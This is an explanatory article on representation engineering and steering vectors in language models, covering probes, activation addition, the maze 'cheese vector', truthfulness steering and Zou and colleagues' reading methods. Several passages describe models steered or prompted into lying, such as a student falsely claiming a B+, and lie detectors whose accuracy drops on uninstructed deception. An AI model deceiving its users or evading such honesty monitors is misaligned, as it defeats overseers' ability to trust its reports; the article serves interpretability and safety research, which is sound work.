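# Representation engineering and steering vectors: from language-model text to agent decisions

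## What does it mean to read and steer a model's internal representations?

Representation engineering is a set of techniques for measuring and changing the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Researchers apply it mostly to large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. They look for a direction in the space of those numbers that tracks a concept such as honesty or risk. Reading means measuring how far the network's internal state lies along that direction, and steering means pushing the state along it. Andy Zou and colleagues named the approach in October 2023. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) is a survey of the approach that draws on more than 130 papers.

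The Center for AI Safety's *Representation Engineering*, a summary for lay readers, compares the method to watching a brain in an MRI scanner. A scanner gives a blurred, indirect picture of the brain, but someone who runs a neural network on their own machine can record every internal number exactly, overwrite any of them, and rerun the same input to see what changes. It is harder to work out what the numbers mean.

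### From text to the next token

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that anyone can download, both with a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and vectors of 2,880 numbers. The smaller model has 24 layers and the larger has 36.

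Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "she" can pick up something from the name three sentences back. The feed-forward part works on one token's vector at a time. Neither part replaces the vector. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out, each part computes an update and adds it to what was already there:

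h after the layer = h before the layer + attention update + feed-forward update

This running total is the residual stream. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation, which researchers also call a hidden state or an internal representation. Activations change with the input, unlike weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. In the smaller gpt-oss model, a 1,000-token prompt produces 24,000 activations, one for each token at each layer, or about 69 million numbers in total.

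After the last layer, the model rescales the final activation and multiplies it by a large table, the unembedding matrix, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one. Only the final activation at the last position is used to compute these scores. No position can attend to later ones, so, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes, only the last position has access to the whole input.

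The model computes each of those scores as a dot product, multiplying the activation number by number with the token's list of numbers and adding up the results. Its output stage therefore measures the activation against 201,088 fixed directions. In representation engineering, researchers make the same kind of measurement, but they choose the direction and can measure at any layer.

The additive design also explains why steering is easy to carry out. Each component of the network adds a vector to the residual stream, and a researcher can add another in the same way. Part of the added vector's effect reaches the token scores directly. The rest passes through the later layers, whose response to the changed activation can't be predicted by simple addition.

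Most models keep a single running total, but some of the newest do not. DeepSeek (2026) widened the residual stream in its V4 models into several parallel streams that the network mixes as it goes. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, point out that most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not carry over directly. They trained a small model with four streams, set two of them to zero, and then restored one of the two. On average, restoring one stream undid between 58% and 84% of the damage to the model's predictions, depending on the pair. The streams evidently duplicate a good deal of information, so an edit to one may leave much of the same information intact in another.

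### Reading and editing along a direction

A direction is a vector v with as many numbers in it as an activation has. Researchers often scale it to length one, since what matters is where it points. The reading of an activation h along v is the dot product h·v. If v really does track honesty, say, then a high reading means that the honesty-related property is strongly present, and a negative reading means its opposite. (Whether concepts correspond to directions at all is a disputed empirical question.)

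There are two basic edits. The first adds the direction, multiplied by a steering strength a:

h' = h + a·v

The second projects the direction out, which removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

h' = h − (h·v)v

The second formula holds when v has length one; for any other length, the subtracted part must be divided by v·v. Wehner and colleagues found that addition is the most popular steering operation.

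For example, if h = (2, −1, 3) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then v has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the reading is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 0.4. Steering with a strength of 5 adds 5v = (3, 4, 0) to h. Projecting v out of h subtracts 0.4v = (0.24, 0.32, 0).

| State | Activation | Reading along v | Length of activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, −1, 3) | 0.4 | 3.74 |
| After adding 5v | (5, 3, 3) | 5.4 | 6.56 |
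| After projecting v out | (1.76, −1.32, 3) | 0 | 3.72 |

Whatever the reading was before, addition raises it by exactly 5 and projecting out brings it to zero. For this activation, adding v with a strength of −0.4 would have had the same result as projecting out, but on another activation with a reading of 3 it would have left 2.6. Projection is therefore the natural choice for testing what a model does without a property. To introduce a property that was missing, a researcher has to use addition.

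The last column of the table matters because the gpt-oss models, like many others, rescale each activation by its overall size before every attention and feed-forward step. Neither edit changes the third number, which stays at 3. But the vector 5v is longer than the original activation, so adding it reduces the third number from 80% of the activation's length to 46%. After rescaling, whatever that number represents is fainter to the next layer. A large enough addition along one direction weakens everything else in the activation in the same way.

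So a steering strength of 5 can't be interpreted without knowing how large the activations are. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore measure strength in units of how much activations ordinarily vary along the steering direction. Researchers also have to choose which layers and tokens to steer. The methods surveyed by Wehner and colleagues range from editing a single layer to editing nearly all of them. Some edit the activations at every token the model generates, while others edit only those at the last token of the prompt.

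Implementing this takes little code. vgel.me's *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, a blog post with a working software library, shows the loop that passes an activation through the layers, with an added step that adds the vector. The post's example prompt is a question about what Mistral-7B would tell the boss after arriving late because of a party. Unsteered, the model drafts an apology that blames "unforeseen circumstances". With an honesty vector at strength −2, it proposes to tell the boss that the sky was green and that it had not gone out the day before, and adds in brackets that it had in fact gone out on the moon. At −1.5 it gives a usable lie, that the party was a work event. These single outputs are weak evidence about honesty in general, but they show that steering too strongly can produce nonsense instead of a plausible lie.

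### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering

People usually change a model's behavior by changing its input or its weights. Prompting adds tokens to the input, such as the instruction "be honest". This changes the activations, but the user doesn't control how. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights by training on example outputs until the model produces more outputs like them. Steering edits the activations while the model runs and leaves the input and weights unchanged. An operator can turn it off or make it stronger for the next request.

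Steering and fine-tuning overlap. Adding the same vector to every token at some layer is equivalent to adding a constant bias to that layer's output, and one could save that bias with the model's weights. The more useful distinction is where the change comes from. In steering, the researcher first finds a direction that goes with a concept and then shifts the activations along it. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) compared such directions with those learned by two light forms of fine-tuning. The fine-tuned directions changed the model's behaviour effectively but detected the concept only slightly better than random directions. Directions taken from probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) worked for both steering and detection.

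Steering also allows a better-controlled experiment than prompting does. A researcher can add the same vector at the same strength in a questionnaire and in a gambling task, whereas the same words can affect the model differently in each. Kocielnik and colleagues used steering for this reason, and found that a steered model's answers about its willingness to take risks need not match its behavior.

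Steering requires someone to change a model's activations partway through its computation. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, and OpenAI acknowledges that after release it cannot revoke access or add further safeguards. Only the developer can steer a closed model. Bolin (2026), an OpenAI engineer, explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, that models usually run behind an interface that takes in text and returns text, so outside users never see the activations. This limits the evidence, because outsiders cannot repeat steering experiments on the strongest closed models. The four models that Kocielnik and colleagues steered have 7 or 8 billion parameters each, and those of Hsu and colleagues range from 1 to 70 billion.

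### From tokens to decisions

A language-model agent is a language model in a loop. A program sends the model a prompt that describes a task, and the model generates text. A parser, which is ordinary software, finds the action in that text, such as a command to list the files in a folder or a choice of button. The program carries out the action, appends the generated text and the result to the prompt, and sends the extended prompt back to the model. Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, write this step as P(t+1) = (P(t), C(t), F(t)), where P is the prompt, C the model's completion and F the feedback. According to Bolin, a coding agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times for one request.

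An agent's action is the command that a parser extracts from the model's generated text. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) defines the parser as a fixed function outside the model that takes the whole text and returns only the executable command. Any reasoning or formatting around the command has no direct effect on the outside world.

Controlling a model's words may not control its decisions. A steering vector changes the model's activations token by token, but an agent's decision is a command that a parser extracts after many tokens, perhaps thousands. A vector could make every sentence of the reasoning sound more cautious without changing the final command. It could also change a single word that is the command and, through the environment's feedback, change everything that comes after.

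Rahn and colleagues found a simple case in which making an agent's text more random did not make its actions more random. Their agent repeatedly chose between two buttons with noisy payoffs, and it tended to settle on one button early, even when both paid the same on average. To counter this, they raised the sampling temperature, the setting that makes the choice of each token more random, until the output was too garbled to parse. The agent still kept committing to one button.

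Steering can also fail, even when it targets activations that predict something about the model's decision. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid with a key and a locked door. They could predict fairly well how settled the choice of move was from the activations over the last dozen tokens of reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.77, against 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning). But adding a direction associated with a particular move to those activations produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector of equal length. Even replacing the entire stretch of activations with one from a different decision redirected the move only 20.8% of the time, at the best layer they tested.

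Plain text did far better than the steering vector. Okcu and colleagues appended one sentence to the reasoning, asserting that the model's second-favourite move was correct. The model switched to that move every time if it had so far put less than 70% probability on the move it would otherwise have made, and in 62.5% of cases even if it had put at least 95% on it. Late timing can't fully explain why the vector failed. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, but the sentence often changed even choices that were nearly settled. The negative result covers only one 9 × 9 grid and the layers and edits that Okcu and colleagues tried. In the button task, where adjusting the temperature had failed, Rahn and colleagues found a steering vector that made the agent explore more.

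## Where did the idea come from?

The arithmetic behind steering is a decade older than the name "representation engineering". In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) reported that they could add and subtract the vectors that neural networks learn for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result very close to the vector for "queen". Each word had one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appeared in, so nobody was yet editing a computation while it ran.

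### Word vectors and probes

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, turned the observation into a test of 19,544 questions. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", they computed

x = v(biggest) − v(big) + v(small)

and took the word whose vector pointed most nearly the same way as x. Only the exact word counted as correct. Their skip-gram model, a small network trained to predict the words near a given word, got 55% of the questions about meaning right and 59% of those about grammar. An older type of network trained on the same text managed 9% and 36%.

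The search skips the words that appear in the question, which makes the test easier than it looks. If the offset from "big" to "biggest" is short, adding it to "small" may give a point whose nearest word is still "small". Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, called the standard test flawed but still found real regularities in several popular sets of word vectors. They pointed out that the test mixes up two properties. One is that the vectors from countries to capitals might all point roughly the same way, even for a wrong pair such as France and London. The other is that the correct pairs might share a more exact offset that wrong pairs don't. Steering can often work with only the first property. To push text from hostile to friendly, it may be enough that hostile and friendly examples differ on average along some direction.

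Word vectors are only the input to a network, and researchers also wanted to know what the later layers represent. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed training a simple classifier on the activations of each layer. In its usual two-class form, the probe computes

p = sigmoid(θ·h)

where h is the activation, θ is a direction learned from labelled examples, and the sigmoid function squeezes the result into a probability. The dot product θ·h is a reading along θ, in the sense of the previous section. Alain and Bengio found that the classes became steadily easier to separate at deeper layers. They put this down to the last layer, which is a linear classifier itself, so that training pushes the earlier layers to prepare the data for it. Researchers still use the method on language models. *LPASS* (2025) describes the typical arrangement,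 with a probe after every layer that predicts some simple property, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output.

### One vector for one sentence

By 2020, researchers had started steering language models by changing their activations. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) names the Plug and Play Language Model as an early predecessor. That model used a separate classifier for each attribute, such as a topic, to search for a small change to the activations that would make the text match the attribute more closely.

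Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, set themselves a more extreme task: to find a single vector that makes an unmodified model write a particular sentence. They used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. For a target sentence with tokens x₁ to x_T, they started from a random vector z and adjusted it step by step to maximise

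Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1), z)

which is the log probability that the model gives to the whole sentence when z is added to its activations. The weights stayed frozen. They then gave the model only a start marker and the finished vector, and let it write.

The method worked almost perfectly when the vector was added in the middle of the network. The model reproduced the test sentences exactly when the vector was added at layer 6 or 7 for every token, and adding it only at the first token still gave an overlap score above 99 out of 100. The score fell to 34 when the vector was added at the input, and to below 7 when it was added just before the output. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the input layer holds only low-level information, and that too little of the network remains after the last layer to turn the vector into a sentence.

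Perfect recovery is less impressive because the vector has more than enough room to store the text. Subramani and colleagues estimated that a 128-word sentence takes up about 896 bytes as text and the vector takes up 1,536. So they also tested sentences with their words shuffled and strings of random tokens. Recovery was worse for the shuffled sentences and worst for the random strings, so it depended on what the model had learned about English.

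The study's experiment on restaurant reviews comes closest to later steering. Subramani and colleagues averaged the vectors for 100 positive sentences, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added the difference to the vector of a new sentence. At a strength of 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". When they steered from positive to negative, "the taste is excellent!" didn't change at strength 1, turned into a loop about bitter taste at 1.5, and became "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. This is the same kind of arithmetic as in the "king" and "queen" example, but done inside a running language model. The method still needed a separate optimisation for every sentence to be altered.

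### The cheese vector

One of the first steering vectors made by subtracting one activation from another acted on an agent that produced no text. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. At each step, the network receives a picture of the maze and outputs probabilities for moving in each of four directions and for staying put. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes heads for it and sometimes for the top-right corner.

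Mini and colleagues could partly predict whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner. They studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two split at a fork. Using three distances in the maze, they predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they accounted for the number of steps, although only the steps should matter to an agent that has to walk.

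About halfway through this network, the activation consists of 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, or 32,768 numbers in total. Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with cheese, ran it again with the cheese deleted, and subtracted:

cheese vector = activation with cheese − activation without cheese

The agent stood on its starting square in both runs, but the researchers subtracted the resulting vector at every step of its walk. On the starting square, this just restores the activation for a maze without cheese. On every other square, the input image is different, and the network's training included no such edits. The researchers made a "top-right vector" in a similar way, by redrawing a maze so that a path led all the way into the top-right corner and subtracting the original maze's activation from the redrawn maze's. They tested both vectors at the forks of 100 mazes.

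| Edit | Effect on the agent's path |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to turn towards the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect |
| Add the top-right vector | More likely to turn towards the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | No less likely to turn towards the corner |
| Subtract the cheese vector and add the top-right vector | Both effects at once, in the example shown |

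The cheese vector seems to represent something like "there is cheese here", which would explain why subtracting it works but adding it does little when the network already detects the cheese. After the subtraction, the network often behaved exactly as if the cheese had been removed from the picture. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two tiles of the same place. The explanation does not fit every maze, since in a few of them the edited network behaved differently from one with no cheese to find. Where it does fit, the edit changed the network's information about the maze and may have left the agent's tendency to seek cheese unchanged.

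Mini and colleagues could also send the agent to places they chose. They looked through the 128 grids and found eleven whose high values follow the cheese around the maze. Setting a single number in one of these grids to 5.5 often drew the agent to the matching spot. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct route to each square. In 13 × 13 mazes the score was 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 for an edit to all eleven grids. These per-move averages make the method look a little better than it is, because an agent that scores 0.647 on a ten-step route has only about a 1% chance of making every move correctly. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were harder to reach. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

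The maze agent's network outputs each move directly in one pass. A language-model agent writes text before it acts, so the maze result can't show whether a vector would still affect the agent's action after that text.

### Truthful directions

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used probes to find directions, then tested whether those directions affected a model's answers. They took the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and paired them with true and false answers. They ran the resulting 5,918 labelled examples through LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta.

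They looked at attention heads. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each contributes its own vector to the residual stream. Li and colleagues trained one probe per head to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% on examples kept out of training. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, and shifted the output of each one while the model wrote its answer:

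head output' = head output + α·σ·θ

Here θ is the truthful direction for that head, σ is how much the head's activations usually vary along that direction, and α is the steering strength. They set α to 15 in the main LLaMA-7B test and repeated the shift for every new token.

Li and colleagues compared several choices for θ and found that the mean difference between true and false examples worked better than the probe's own direction. Their score multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, so that a model couldn't do well by answering "I have no comment" to everything. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with the probe's directions and 42.3% with the mean difference. Random pushes of similar strength barely helped, so the choice of direction matters, and the direction that best separates two classes is evidently not always the one that changes behaviour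 most.

| Model and method | Truthful (%) | Truthful × informative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 | 30.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 47.1 | 36.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, example answers in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, steered | 49.1 | 43.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, examples and steering | 53.5 | 51.4 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 | 32.5 |
| Alpaca, steered | 66.6 | 65.1 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 | 51.5 |
| Vicuna, steered | 88.6 | 74.0 |

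For LLaMA-7B, each method had access to only 5% of the questions. Steering beat fine-tuning on the combined score, but putting example answers in the prompt beat steering. The largest gains came with Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. For these two models, Li and colleagues found the directions on one half of the questions and tested them on the other half. But steering lowered Vicuna's informativeness from about 93% to 84% (the second column divided by the first).

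The gains on other tests were smaller. With the same directions and settings, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge.

Li and colleagues took their results as a sign that a model may represent the truth internally while writing something false. They pointed to a gap of about 40 percentage points between the accuracy of their probes and that of the model's own answers. The steering result is better evidence than this gap, because the comparison is uneven. A probe only has to sort ready-made answers into true and false, and would get half of them right by guessing.

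### Two prompts and a subtraction

Turner and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the maze study, brought its recipe to language models in August 2023. Their method, Activation Addition, needs no labelled dataset and no training. The user writes two short prompts that differ in the property of interest, for example "Love" and "Hate". The software runs both through the model, records the activations h₊ and h₋ at one layer, and adds the scaled difference to the activations h of the prompt that the user actually wants to continue:

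h' = h + c·(h₊ − h₋)

GPT-2-XL continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the Love − Hate vector, it continued the same prompt with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

For their showpiece examples, Turner and colleagues tried various prompt pairs until they had some that worked, then printed the most compelling of three outputs for each. Their measurements on a wedding vector are more informative. They made the vector by subtracting the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings". For each of the model's 48 layers, they applied the vector at that layer and generated 200 continuations of "I went up to my friend and said". The sixth layer worked best, with a wedding-related word in more than 90% of continuations, compared with about 2% without steering.

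They also checked for side effects. On web documents, the vector improved the model's predictions of text about weddings and hardly affected its predictions of other text. On ConceptNet, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, it barely changed how often the model's top guesses included the right answer. These results are reassuring, but the ConceptNet test covered only one vector on simple recall, and the team did not test reasoning. A vector made from only two prompts may also pick up accidental differences between them. The later method Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs instead.

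### What was missing in October 2023

Researchers had no common procedure for finding a direction. Subramani and colleagues used optimisation. Li and colleagues trained probes on labelled answers, and a few hundred were enough. Turner and colleagues needed two prompts and some trial and error. They also edited different parts of different models and scored the results differently, so nobody could tell which method was best. Zou and colleagues later compared Activation Addition with their own methods on TruthfulQA.

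Tests of causation were patchy. If adding a vector changes the output, the model responds to that vector, but it may not normally use the same direction to produce the behaviour. A stronger test is to remove the direction and see whether the behaviour disappears, with random directions as a control. Li and colleagues used random directions as a control, but they tested their own directions by adding them rather than removing them. The closest thing to a removal test was subtracting the cheese vector, in a 3.5-million-parameter network that processed images.

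The evidence also covered few concepts. Truthfulness and sentiment had been tested on benchmarks, while steering toward weddings had been measured only by counting wedding-related words. For properties such as fear or the pursuit of power, little beyond individual examples suggested that a language model had a usable direction.

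## How did Zou and colleagues find directions for concepts such as honesty?

Researchers had lacked a common procedure for finding a direction. Zou and colleagues, a team from the Center for AI Safety and several universities, supplied one, along with a list of tests of what the direction does. They presented both as part of a different way of studying neural networks.

### Starting from the concept

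Zou and colleagues start from a concept, such as honesty, and look for a pattern across the whole activation that changes when honesty changes. They leave open which parts of the network produced the pattern. Many other researchers who look inside networks work in mechanistic interpretability, where they try to reverse-engineer a network into something like source code. They pick a behaviour, find the neurons and attention heads that produce it, and work out how those parts connect to form a circuit.

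They took their terms for this contrast from neuroscience. On the Sherringtonian view, cognition comes from the connections between neurons, so one explains it by tracing the wiring. On the Hopfieldian view, it comes from patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons, and one explains it by describing the space of those patterns. ("Hopfieldian" does not refer here to Hopfield networks, an early kind of artificial neural network.)

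Part of Zou and colleagues' case against relying on circuits is that finding one takes a lot of manual work. They also cite experiments in which researchers deleted entire layers and the network kept working surprisingly well, which they consider incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. The experiments don't rule out such an account, because a network with several redundant circuits for the same job would also survive the loss of a layer. Their analogy with psychology is more persuasive. They argue that one could in principle derive psychology from neurotransmitters, but that this isn't a useful way to study it.

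A weakness of the top-down approach is that it doesn't explain why a direction correlates with a concept. If the honest examples are also longer or more obedient than the dishonest ones, the direction may track length or obedience. Most of the later criticism is about this problem.

### Linear Artificial Tomography

Zou and colleagues call their procedure Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), named after brain scanning. The researcher writes prompts that bring out a concept such as honesty, records the model's activations, and fits a direction to those activations.

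Zou and colleagues used different prompts for concepts that the model can judge and functions that it can carry out. For truthfulness as a concept, the prompt starts with "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", gives a question and an answer, and ends with the unfinished sentence "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". Their readings of utility (how good or bad a situation is) were much less accurate when they fed in scenarios without the surrounding template.

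For a function such as honesty, Zou and colleagues write two prompts. The first is "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and the second replaces "an honest person" with "a dishonest person". They then fill in the same statement as the model's reply to both prompts. All the statements are true, so the model never lies in these examples, even when the prompt instructs it to be dishonest.

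Next, the researcher chooses which token's activation to record. For concepts, the default is the last token of the prompt, just before the model would answer. For functions, Zou and colleagues use every token of the reply, reasoning that the model has to be honest or dishonest at each token it generates. They cut the reply off after each token in turn and record the activation at the last remaining token, so a 12-token statement gives 12 pairs of activations.

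The last token isn't always the best place to take a reading. In one test, Zou and colleagues added a hint to the prompt in which the user suggests a random answer and asks what the model thinks. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the hint lowered the accuracy of last-token readings on the utility task from 79.2% to 67.8%. The accuracy of readings from the word "happiness", earlier in the prompt, fell only from 76.5% to 74.6%. The last token probably carries some of the answer that the model is about to give, including the effect of the hint. On a set of science exam questions, though, readings in the largest model were less accurate from one token of the concept word than from the last token.

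To turn the activations into a direction, Zou and colleagues subtract one activation in each pair from the other. This removes much of what the two prompts have in common, such as their topic. They scale the differences to a standard size and use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences vary most. They call this direction the reading vector. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough.

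PCA has a catch here. It normally starts by subtracting the average of all the points, and if every difference is "honest minus dishonest", the average is what the researcher is looking for. Suppose that activations have two numbers, that the first tracks honesty and the second is noise, and that two pairs give the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1):

| | Differences | Average | After subtracting the average | Direction found |
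|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs left alone | (4, 1), (4, −1) | (4, 0) | (0, 1), (0, −1) | Second axis (noise) |
| One sign flipped | (4, 1), (−4, 1) | (0, 1) | (4, 0), (−4, 0) | First axis (honesty) |

Both differences point mostly along the first axis, but centring wipes out what they share and leaves only the noise. Flipping one of them keeps the honesty part from cancelling. This is why the formula for functions multiplies every other difference by −1:

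(−1)^i · (A⁺ᵢ − A⁻ᵢ)

Here A⁺ᵢ and A⁻ᵢ are the activations of pair i under the two instructions. For concepts, Zou and colleagues usually pair examples at random. The example with more of the concept therefore comes first about half the time, so the differences between paired activations already have mixed signs.

PCA finds an axis but doesn't determine which end means "honest". Zou and colleagues use labelled examples to choose the end and to pick the best layer. They call the method unsupervised because finding the axis itself takes no labels. That description is fair for concepts but less so for functions, where the researcher already knows which activation came from which instruction and could average the differences. In the example above, averaging gives (4, 0) without any flipping.

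To score a new text for the concept, one takes the dot product of its activation and the reading vector. PCA sometimes picks up a superficial feature of the examples instead of the concept, because there are only a few dozen examples and each activation has thousands of numbers. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of their runs did much worse for this reason.

### Reading truthfulness

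The main test used MC1, a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Each question has one correct answer and four or five wrong ones, according to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a post by the benchmark's creators. Under standard scoring, the model gets a question right if it assigns the correct answer the highest log probability. Zou and colleagues instead put each answer into their truthfulness template and chose the one with the highest reading.

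Zou and colleagues found the direction three times, using a different set of examples each time: 50 science exam questions, five question-and-answer pairs that a LLaMA-2 model wrote, and six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA, with a false answer added to each. They also tried asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-point scale from "very low" to "very high".

| LLaMA-2-Chat model | Standard scoring (%) | Asking for a rating (%) | Reading the direction (%) |
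|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 |
| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 |

The ranges cover the three sources of examples. Scores were similar even though the examples were so different, which is good evidence that the direction isn't just a quirk of one dataset. But asking the 70B model for a rating (middle column) gives at least 70% of the improvement over standard scoring that reading the direction does. For the 13B model, asking works about as well as reading the direction. Only the smallest model has much information in its activations that is missing from its ratings.

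Answer style may account for some of the score. *Judging by the Cover*, a 2026 audit, trained a classifier on six surface features of TruthfulQA answers, such as their length and whether they open with a negation. Without seeing the questions, it labelled answers as true or false with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Zou and colleagues did not fit their directions to the benchmark's answers the way the audit fitted its classifier, so style may not have raised their score, but their test can't rule that out.

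Readings were also more accurate on ordinary question-answering benchmarks than a model that had the same examples in its prompt. Averaged over three model sizes, they scored 59.2% against 48.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but the gap was small on CommonsenseQA, at 68.7% against 67.9%. Given pairs of scenarios, Zou and colleagues could identify the more probable event 92.6% of the time and the riskier one 90.7% of the time, but accuracy was lower for power, at 72.5%.

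They also checked whether the readings fit together. Risk is expected loss, so it should follow from how likely the bad outcomes are and how bad they would be:

risk = Σ P(outcome) × max(0, −U(outcome))

They had a model write five plausible consequences for each action. They then read the probability and utility of each consequence from the activations and used these to compute the risk. On a logarithmic scale, the computed risk rose roughly in line with the risk read directly from the activations, most clearly in the earlier layers. This suggests that the directions for probability, utility and risk are somewhat coherent, but a similar correlation could arise if all three tend to respond to alarming text.

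### Reading honesty

A truthful model avoids saying false things, while an honest model says what it believes. Someone who sincerely repeats a myth is honest but not truthful. A model can therefore fail TruthfulQA because it doesn't know the answer or because it doesn't report what it knows, and only the second is dishonest.

The honesty direction comes from the pairs of "honest person" and "dishonest person" prompts. On new examples of the same kind, Zou and colleagues used the direction to predict which instruction the model had received, and were right more than 90% of the time. This is limited evidence that the direction tracks honesty, because the replies are the same true statements in both conditions and a direction that tracked only the instruction would also pass.

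Later work found that a lie detector can be much better at detecting instructed lies than other lies. Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher lie score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), one type of detector scored between 0.90 and 1.00 when the model was instructed to deceive, but only between 0.53 and 0.72 when it deceived without instruction. This was not Zou and colleagues' detector, but the result shows that a detector that works on instructed lies may work poorly on others.

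Zou and colleagues tested their direction on a handful of examples of lies the model had not been told to tell. Their lie detector scores each token by adding up the negated honesty readings from the middle 20 layers. In one scenario, the model plays a student who got a D− and threw away the teacher's gradebook. The teacher asks all the students to report their own grades, and the model says it would report the D−. When the user adds that the student needs to avoid a bad grade, the model claims a B+, and the lie score goes up.

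The detector also flagged text that wasn't a lie. In the honest gradebook answer, the model wrote that lying about the grade might be tempting but that honesty is important, and the detector flagged "say that I did better". It also flagged hallucinations, which may be mistakes rather than lies. A similar detector for immorality flagged "use the gun" in a harmless output. Zou and colleagues suggest that the honesty detector responds to thinking about lying as well as to lying itself. They didn't measure how often it was wrong, and left a full evaluation to later research.

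### Four kinds of evidence

An accurate reading, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the model uses the direction. Zou and colleagues therefore list four kinds of experiment. They compare the third to lesion studies in neuroscience and the fourth to rescue experiments in genetics.

| Kind of evidence | Experiment | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Use the reading to classify new examples | The direction tracks the concept |
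| Manipulation | Strengthen or suppress the direction and compare the output with a baseline | The direction affects behaviour |
| Termination | Remove the direction and measure the loss of performance | The model needs the direction |
| Recovery | Remove the concept completely, then restore only the direction | The direction is enough |

Zou and colleagues used utility to show why one kind isn't enough. They gave LLaMA-2-Chat-13B pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other, and found a direction for utility in five ways: by PCA, by sorting the activations into two clusters and subtracting one centre from the other, by taking the mean difference between labelled examples, by logistic regression (a standard probe), and by subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love".

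Zou and colleagues tested the utility direction in three ways. In the correlation test, they used it to classify new pairs. In the manipulation test, they cut 250 scenarios off halfway and had the model continue each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. They then used a sentiment classifier to check whether the continuation was more positive with the direction added. In the termination test, they projected the direction out and measured how much accuracy dropped. They did not report a recovery test for utility.

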